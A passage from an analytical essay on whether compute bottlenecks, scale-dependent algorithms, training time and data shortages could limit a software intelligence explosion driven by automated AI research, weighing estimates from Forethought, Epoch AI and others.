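| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labour | With 1,000× | With 100,000× | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
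| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Whether ρ is −0.4 or 0 makes little difference with ten times as much labour, but it changes the result by a factor of more than six with a thousand times as much. The higher caps would also take a very large increase in labour to approach. At ρ = −0.1, a hundred thousand times today's labour reaches only about a fifteenth of the cap.

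Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this formula to argue against a software explosion. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrowed one from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. That gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of five to six times today's pace. Epoch AI concludes that such a σ would end the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to Forethought, other economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

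Epoch AI also found that, among the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far labour could replace them. Epoch AI added, when GPT-4.5 was a current model, that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated a lot of research work without a dramatic speed-up. That point is weaker now that coding agents are far more capable.

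The caps also depend on the equal weights, which favour acceleration. In a competitive market, compute's weight should match its share of research spending, which *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts at 59–75%. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the cap falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

### Forethought's replies

Forethought argues that ρ is probably higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Its first argument is that the existing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would multiply labour by thousands. Economists like the formula because its mathematics is convenient, and nobody has tested it over anything like that range. The error could go in either direction, so this is as good a reason not to rely on a cap of 102 as it is not to rely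 on a cap of 5.7.

Economists who look at longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, which suggests a weaker bottleneck. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a sudden influx of workers is not much use with the existing machines, but over time businesses invent ways of working that suit the new mix. Forethought thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. In principle, enough of them could replace the chips completely by doing a neural network's arithmetic themselves, though nobody expects this to be practical. But businesses in the rest of the economy found their new methods through years of trial and error. If AI researchers need experiments to learn how to manage with fewer experiments, fast thinking speeds up only part of the reorganisation.

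Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median guess was six times faster. This is slightly above the cap at ρ = −0.4 and assumes no superhuman ability, though it rests on only eight people's guesses.

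A sceptic can object that one brilliant researcher is equivalent to many ordinary ones, in which case the cap still applies. So this reply works only if smarter researchers learn more from each experiment. The cap in the formula is proportional to K, so it doubles if they learn twice as much from each hour of experimental compute.

Forethought also thinks the caps are too low. It finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited research labour could run experiments at smaller scale, stop bad ones early, optimise every part of the software and come up with much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment, so a manufacturing estimate would miss much of this. Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

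I don't think anyone should put much weight on that range as a measurement.

The argument relies on intuitions about the point in dispute, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. But it turns an abstract parameter into something working researchers can debate.

The last of these replies is that AI can improve by several routes, such as scaffolding or better data, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. That is true, but that route must also have enough room for improvement. If AI researchers concentrate on work that needs few experiments, they may quickly use up the easy gains there.

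### Running more experiments on the same chips

Forethought's most direct reply is that the second input is not fixed. Researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment uses. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability and twice as many AI researchers. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace for any value of ρ, so the cap disappears.

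The sceptic responds that only near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, are useful. Suppose a company has as much computing power for experiments as it uses for its largest training run, and a useful experiment takes 1% of that amount. It can run 100 such experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, its experimental compute does twice as much work, but so does its largest training run. A useful experiment must then also do twice as much work, so the company can still run only 100.

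Forethought answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. This depends on whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, which Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls a key crux of the debate. A company could also hold its models' capability constant for a while and use each improvement to reduce the computing power they need. Its experiments would then need less computing power too, although the company would be gaining more AI researchers without making them more capable.

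Forethought also points to history. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, but it did not.

This historical evidence is weaker than it looks. In the comments on the forum version of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one reader pointed out that a company can spend a hundred times more on each model and still put half its training compute into 500 experiments at 0.1% scale. Davidson thought that companies' training runs had outgrown their supply of compute, but said he was not confident. The number of researchers also grew over the decade, and their extra work may have made up for a shortage of experiments. Still, the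 history counts against the extreme view that labour can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

### Whether today's inputs are in balance

Setting K and L both to 1 today, with equal weights, assumes that neither input is already in short supply. Another commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* challenged this assumption with the example of a company that has today's chips and a single employee, Bob, who is as able as a typical AI researcher but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob applied the formula with ρ = −0.4, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could speed up his work only a few times over. Yet real AI companies are far more than a few times faster than Bob. A company with today's staff and only an abacus could use the formula to conclude, just as wrongly, that modern chips would speed up its work only a few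 times over.

The commenter made a similar argument from history. Experimental compute has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, while labour on leading AI systems has grown by three or four. If ρ were far below zero, labour should have become a hard bottleneck by now. Companies would also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips get cheaper, but they clearly aren't.

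Davidson accepted the historical argument as a further reason to put ρ above −0.2, at least when K means raw computing power. He found the example of Bob less convincing. Bob can't use the chips he has, so his company would pay nothing for more, whereas real companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and also want more chips. That suggests that neither input is a hard bottleneck today. Davidson also thought that the near-frontier version of the objection still holds. The number of near-frontier experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude, and effective labour has perhaps grown only tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality, so even ρ = −0.4 is compatible with that history.

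In a harder case for the near-frontier version, the commenter imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of them only as good as OpenAI's median researcher. The commenter guessed that the aliens would make progress about ten times more slowly. It would then be a strange coincidence if staff ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, made little difference. Davidson said this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a fatal one. A defender can reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, and that human companies happen to be near the point where more labour stops helping.

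In a small test, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeat eight research projects on much more powerful chips with a matched budget. The better chips didn't help. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, which the paper attributes to the agent's poor experiment design. Researchers who are weak enough may therefore gain little from extra compute, as the defender would predict. But automated reviewers scored the agents' papers higher than human reviewers did, and the test doesn't cover the case that matters for the feedback loop, in which excellent researchers have too few chips.

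### What four laboratories bought

An estimate of σ from AI research itself would make the dispute much easier to settle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from how much compute and research labor AI companies buy. σ is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to researchers rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy far more compute per researcher, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

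Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year. Wages came from company accounts where possible and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Research compute is the roughest figure. They calculated it as a third of each company's estimated training compute, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

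Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using two definitions of K. In the baseline, K is raw research compute. In the alternative, K is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
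| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main baseline estimate, with a standard error of 0.34, makes labour an excellent substitute for compute. The alternative, with a standard error of 0.18, makes it no substitute at all. (In theory σ can't be negative, so −0.10 amounts to zero.)

Both results come from the same purchases. The price of a unit of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, and companies used vastly more compute per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of switching to researchers, who had become relatively cheaper, which looks as if research needs both in fixed proportions. The result therefore depends on whether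 the input is counted as units of computing power or as near-frontier experiments.

Both versions are hard to trust. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed the estimate completely. The alternative has worse data. Whitfill and Wu set research compute to a third of training compute everywhere, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show companies running fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Both versions also treat all labour as equally skilled and cover years in which humans did nearly all the research.

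The last row of the table deserves more attention than Whitfill and Wu give it. They describe it as qualitatively similar to the other results, but its σ of 0.89 is below 1, while the others are above 1. In their model, a σ below 1 rules out explosive growth on fixed chips unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion, which they find implausible. However, a σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and a cap of about 325 times today's pace, far higher than the cap from manufacturing. The estimate is also only about one standard error (0.10) from 1.

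*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a cleaner test, in which researchers get randomly chosen compute budgets and we measure how much they discover. It also proposes testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Both kinds of experiment would be expensive, especially at the scale of leading models.

### How efficiently AI uses experiments

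*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experimental compute good judgement can save, which is close to what Forethought's reply about smarter researchers depends on. The paper uses "research taste" for the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and its benchmark tests the last two.

In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test describes experiments in words. A coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, runs them on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. This separates judgement from programming skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to match a score that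 took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Research taste multiplies K in the production function, so if taste improved that fast in real frontier research, the limit that a fixed stock of chips places on progress would also double every three months.

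Some of the other results support the same conclusion. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no gain. Models have also become better at predicting the results of experiments, which could let them skip some of those experiments. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation between runs allows.

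But the final scores, regardless of how quickly models reached them, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Models now need much less compute to reach expert-level results, while the best result they can reach with the full budget is improving no faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no genuinely new component in any of them, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this counts less against the models than it might seem to.

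The tasks differ from frontier research in several ways. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, the models aren't asked to choose which problem to work on, and they get a clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four tasks, the multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Because each run uses one chip for one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time, not with half as many chips. Most importantly, a single H100 is far too small for a near-frontier experiment. TasteVal is decent evidence that better thinking can replace small experiments, but it barely addresses the sceptic's counter-reply.

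Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their growth rate in two existing forecasting models, and they call the results naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, it raised from 51% to 88% the probability that improvements in taste alone produce accelerating progress. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, it made progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range for the returns to better researchers, but only in a fully automated company. If a third of research spending still goes to humans, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

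### From ρ to the point where the cap binds

A low cap on speed can stop the loop from accelerating long before research gets anywhere near the cap. What matters for acceleration is how much the pace rises when labour rises by 1%. Call this percentage s. With equal weights and fixed compute,

s = L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ)

Labour's share, s, starts at one-half for any value of ρ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for computing power. At ρ = 0, s stays at one-half. At ρ = −0.2, it falls to 0.39 after a tenfold increase in labour, 0.20 after a thousandfold increase and 0.09 after a hundred-thousandfold increase. The returns to software research on fixed chips, r, fall in proportion to s, and the loop stops accelerating when r drops below 1.

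If r on fixed chips starts at r₀, this happens once labour has grown by a factor of (2r₀ − 1)^(−1/ρ):

| ρ | Cap on pace | Growth in labour before acceleration ends, r₀ = 1.2 | The same, r₀ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 5.7× | 2.3× | 16× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 5.4× | 243× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 29× | 59,000× |
| 0 | none | no end from this cause | no end from this cause |

Forethought could not reconstruct Epoch AI's claim that the manufacturing estimate would end an explosion within a tenfold improvement, but the first row may explain it. With r₀ at Forethought's median of 1.2, the loop stops accelerating after little more than one doubling. Raising labour's weight from half to three-quarters increases the 5.4 in the second row to about 19.

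Forethought interprets its range for ρ more optimistically. It says that values between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, and concludes that compute is unlikely to block the early stages of an explosion. Its estimate in the same note, 10–40% for a very large explosion, allows for compute bottlenecks later on. The first table partly supports the claim about the early stages, because even at ρ = −0.2 a thousand times more labour makes research ten times faster. But research would be 32 times faster at ρ = 0, and by the time labour has grown a thousandfold, acceleration has ended in both columns of the ρ = −0.2 row.

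Automation could use up much of this room at once. If the first AI systems able to do all the research immediately multiply labour a thousandfold, then at ρ = −0.2 the loop starts past its turning point. Progress would jump to about ten times its old pace and then slow down. This counts as a halt if the forecast is about whether progress keeps accelerating, but possibly as an explosion if it is about whether several years of progress happen in one.

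A forecaster who is unsure of ρ can estimate the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities she gives to the values of ρ at which it would happen. Suppose she gives 25% to ρ = −0.4, 35% to −0.2, 20% to −0.1 and 20% to 0. Her probability that a thousandfold increase in labour makes research at least ten times faster is then 75%, and her probability that it makes research at least thirty times faster is 20%. Her probability that the loop is still accelerating after that increase should be 40% if r₀ is 2 and 20% if r₀ is 1.2.

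These figures assume that the number of useful experiments stays fixed. Suppose she also thinks there is a 30% chance that small experiments are good enough, so that better software reduces the computing power each one needs and removes the cap. Her 40% probability of continued acceleration then becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, and the 20% becomes 44%. More than two-thirds of that 44% comes from the chance that small experiments are good enough.

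## Algorithms that need large scale, and the time training takes

Small experiments can replace large ones only if methods that help small models also help large ones. Some of the most important methods in AI have been scale-dependent algorithms, which help little in small training runs and more in larger ones. One example is mixture of experts, which divides a neural network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

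Algorithms that need large scale could weaken the software feedback loop in two ways. AI researchers who can run only small experiments may overlook them. Past growth in efficiency may also overstate what research can achieve on a fixed stock of chips, because training runs kept growing and made earlier discoveries more valuable. In that case, estimates of r from past progress are too high.

### How an old discovery can look like new progress

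As training compute C grows, a language model's error at predicting text falls towards a minimum, and the remaining gap roughly follows a power law. Suppose the gap is a·C^(−α) with an old algorithm and b·C^(−β) with a new one. To match a run of size C with the new algorithm, the old one needs f times as much compute, where

f = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, f is the same at every scale, but if β is larger, f grows with C even without further discoveries. With invented exponents of α = 0.10 and β = 0.13, f doubles each time the training run grows tenfold. A company that made its runs a thousand times larger would measure an eightfold gain in efficiency over the old algorithm and might credit its researchers with it, but it would get none of that gain if its supply of chips were fixed.

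### Where the gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data on 230 language models to estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They attributed about a fifth of this gain to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. (This share is calculated with logarithms because gains from different algorithms multiply.) They warned that a fifth could be too low if the transformer had also made it easier to benefit from larger training runs.

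Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for these gains by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, an older kind of language network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for methods they did not test raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 to explain.

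They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. At a low level of performance the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a higher level it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. By contrast, removing the refinements that researchers had made to the transformer since 2017 barely changed how quickly it improved with scale, so the benefits of those refinements do not seem to depend on scale.

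Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the gain from the Chinchilla scaling law, which replaced an earlier rule that gave large models too little data. The mistake became more expensive as runs grew. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of 2023, their extrapolated gains were:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Scale-dependent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | yes |
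| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | yes |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6× | assumed not |
| All together | about 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total. In a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of 20, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period.

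The table also allows a rough estimate of progress at a fixed, large scale. The gains after the early transformer multiply to about 9.6 over six years, a doubling roughly every 22 months, compared with the usual estimate of 8 months. This is probably too pessimistic, because it excludes better data and uses a low estimate of 2-fold for mixture of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that measured larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grows with scale. Using 7 instead of 2 shortens the doubling time to about 14 months. The estimate also leaves out the gain from the transformer itself. If most progress comes from rare discoveries of that size, a forecast depends heavily on how often AI researchers would make another.

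The experiments have serious limits. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers training runs thousands of times larger, so a small error in the exponents would become a large error in the estimated gains. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so LSTMs might scale better with better settings than they did here.

Gundlach and colleagues covered progress only up to 2023 and did not study reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since then. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress came from better data.

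### Whether small experiments would find the next transformer

Josephson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by sorting past advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones do little for small models or even make them worse. They classed layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, as compute-independent because it sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. They classed multi-query attention, which saves memory, as compute-dependent. When it appeared in 2019, researchers mostly tested it on models too small to run short of memory.

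They also tested some of these advances on a version of the language model GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson compares this with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more from the transformer at large scale, and attributes "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances. That share looks too high, because if the transformer raised efficiency 50-fold and the other three advances raised it 3.5-fold, the three account for about a quarter of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The team classified the advances by reading the literature and testing some of them at a single model size, and nearly all the compute-dependent advances it found were the transformer or its derivatives.

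Josephson uses DeepSeek as an example of how much a company can achieve with limited chips. The Chinese company trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most useful methods work best at scale. But the feedback loop would also start at scale, with chips fixed at the enormous number the company had bought by then, so methods that need scale could still help if someone found them.

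Forethought's *Notes* explains why new algorithms might be harder to find on fixed chips. Each increase in the size of training runs opens up a new pool of possible algorithms. Larger runs also make the new algorithms easier to notice, since even a clumsy version of a scale-dependent method can beat a carefully tuned older one if the run is big enough. On fixed chips, AI researchers would be searching a single pool, with no new ones opening up. But if each pool is different, past progress is a poor guide to how much progress the next one will allow. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely.

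Small experiments can help with this search. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's better scaling using models with under 30 million parameters, by comparing how fast the two designs improved with scale instead of which was better at one size. AI researchers could routinely do the same. They would find it harder to identify a method that starts out worse than its rival and overtakes it only in runs too large for them to try.

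### How much scale dependence inflates r

Davidson agrees that scale-dependent algorithms count against an explosion, but argues that the size of the effect depends on how companies measure progress. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The company uses the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms to calculate that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. It concludes that a year of research made training about 3.3 times as efficient.

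This figure is too high for a forecast about fixed chips, because the training run also tripled in size. To correct it, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations, then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match that smaller model. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

Both calculations compare new algorithms with last year's, so the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't count as progress in either. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage of successive mixture-of-experts transformers over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, but the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which gives training runs even less time to grow between measurements.

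The remaining bias can matter when r is near 1. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, correcting that rate from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about 24%, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. If the company measured every quarter, and each quarter's discoveries contributed equally to the scale dependence, the correction would be about 7% and r would stay above 1.

Davidson's argument works best for estimates based on companies' internal measurements. The image-recognition estimate that Davidson and Houlden started from covers a decade of growing training runs, so it needs a larger correction. Replacing their factor of 9/16, and leaving their other adjustments alone, gives:

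| Basis for the correction | Factor applied to r | Final r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute held at 10¹⁶ operations | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Forethought, compute held at 10¹⁸ operations | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden's original factor | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Davidson's invented example, measured yearly | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| The same example, measured quarterly | 0.93 | 2.0 |

The top row is probably too harsh, since 10¹⁶ operations is a trillionth of the training run that Forethought expects for the first AI able to do all AI research. The bottom two rows are only illustrations. They also count every algorithm that researchers found because larger runs revealed it, and measuring more often does not fix this.

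AI companies could replace these guesses with data. Davidson asks them to publish efficiency gains at constant training compute. They would measure these gains by training models with new algorithms at the previous scale and comparing them with the old scaling curve. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and James Tillman discuss the case for publishing such data. It would also help to know how large an experiment had to be before each important algorithm showed a clear benefit.

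These numbers would be very useful to forecasters. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other parameters combined. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the prediction errors OpenAI has published for 13 of its models. But a series of errors over time isn't enough to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs.

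### Waiting for each new model

Even when AI researchers find a better training algorithm, they may have to wait months for a new model to finish training before they benefit from it. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, training runs will last about nine months by around 2027, and Epoch AI expects that runs longer than that won't make economic sense.

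Training time limits how many generations of AI can contribute within a year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, and one run followed another without a break, each generation would have to improve on the last by these factors:

| Length of each run | Runs completed in a year | For 3 years of progress in one | For 10 years of progress in one |
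| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months | 1 | 1,000× | 10 billion× |
| 3 months | 4 | 5.6× | 316× |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.8× | 6.8× |

Three-month runs would therefore make ten years of progress in one year very difficult, but three years of progress might still be feasible.

Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's March 2025 paper, suggest several ways around the delay. AI researchers could improve an existing model with better scaffolding, prompts and fine-tuning, or find ways to modify parts of it without starting again. They could also shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company with two-month runs could use a factor of 3 to shorten them and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. Companies choose long runs today because the extra training is worth the wait. If a model might be out of date within weeks, they would have a strong reason to finish sooner.

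Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much the need to shorten training runs would slow the acceleration. On its median assumptions, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The cycle's speed therefore doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

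By the same reasoning, retraining alone does not turn acceleration into a slowdown. In the growth equation, software's growth rate is proportional to A^x, where x = λ − β, so the pace doubles after 1/x doublings of software. Retraining raises that number to 1/x + 1, which is equivalent to replacing x with x/(1+x), a smaller value that is still positive whenever x is positive. At x = 0.2 the new value is 0.17, a minor change, but at x = 1 it is 0.5, so retraining slows the fastest explosions the most. This assumes that a run with half as much compute takes half as long. Forethought warns that the slowdown could be much larger if companies can't spread the work over enough chips to achieve that.

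Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models in which AI automates all the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. Software initially doubles about once a month. These are the months until progress becomes infinite in the model:

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
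| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

(The last row also starts from a faster pace.) Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long here, far more than the 20% estimated above. The smaller estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as automation speeds up their research, so the runs are already short when the loop closes. A sudden jump to full automation gives them no time to do this.

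A three-month wait before every new model delays every gain but doesn't halt progress, because later gains come no more slowly than earlier ones. Even if training time has a minimum, progress can stay exponential, as in Ord's account. Progress would slow down over time only if the gain from each run shrank or the runs got longer. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each turn of the loop takes, for both main training runs and reinforcement learning, which would show whether the wait is getting shorter.

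A delay can still change a forecast, because it makes several years of progress in one year less likely even if it barely changes the chance of eventual acceleration. It also gives companies time to install more chips. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the stock of chips would grow about 1.6-fold in 5 months and almost fivefold in 16 months, so a slow explosion would soon depend on added hardware as well as better software.

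If companies shorten training runs by using less compute, they may also lose some of the benefit of scale-dependent algorithms. With the invented exponents above, cutting a run's compute tenfold would halve the new algorithm's advantage over the old one. Forethought's calculation doesn't include this loss. A forecaster who thinks progress depends heavily on scale-dependent algorithms should therefore also expect training time to be a more serious bottleneck.

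## Whether AI research runs short of data

If much of past software progress came from better data, AI researchers will need data as well as chips. They could run short of human-written text, tasks with answers a computer can check, or feedback from the physical and social world. AI labour can partly make up for missing text and tasks, but it can get feedback from the world only by interacting with it.

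### Human-written text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the public text worth training on comes to about 300 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. But Davidson points out in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that this trend included ever larger training runs, whereas the chips in a software feedback loop are fixed. Software progress also reduces the amount of data needed, so the loop doesn't depend on a growing supply of text. Researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

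A shortage would still limit how much a company gains from making its models larger. The Chinchilla scaling law has the form

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of adjustable parameters, D is the amount of text and E is an error that no training removes. If D can't grow, a larger model shrinks only the middle term. With the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and a well-balanced model, even an infinitely large model would need only about 8.5 times less text to reach the same error.

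Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, roughly fifty thousand to a million times as many. Larger models can't close this gap, so AI would need a learning algorithm with much better sample efficiency, meaning one that learns a skill from far fewer examples.

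Some progress in training models on less text looks possible. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reached the same error with 5.17 times less text by repeating the text, using larger models and averaging several of them. This takes more computing power and closes 0.7 of the five or six orders of magnitude that separate models from people in data efficiency. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a small model trained on 40 billion tokens that competes with models two to seven times its size trained on 100 to 900 times as much text. The comparison uses standard exams in subjects such as school mathematics and science, and a well-chosen training set may prepare a model for those without teaching it much else.

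AI can also make its own training data. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started with two untrained networks. One wrote short programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The first was rewarded for programs that pushed the second further in the direction it had already been learning. Neither network trained on any natural data, yet the second became steadily better at predicting real text, images and speech as computing power increased. Cowsik and colleagues suggest splitting the data term in the scaling law into universal structure, such as copying and nesting, which can come from computation alone, and facts about a particular world, which have to come from that world. Their networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so this is a proof of concept.

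There is no sign yet that a shortage of text is holding back OpenAI's models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published its models' prediction errors on unseen text. Cotra and Denain calculate that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. However, the test text was OpenAI's own code, so these results might not reveal a shortage of good text in medicine or law.

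### Tasks with checkable answers

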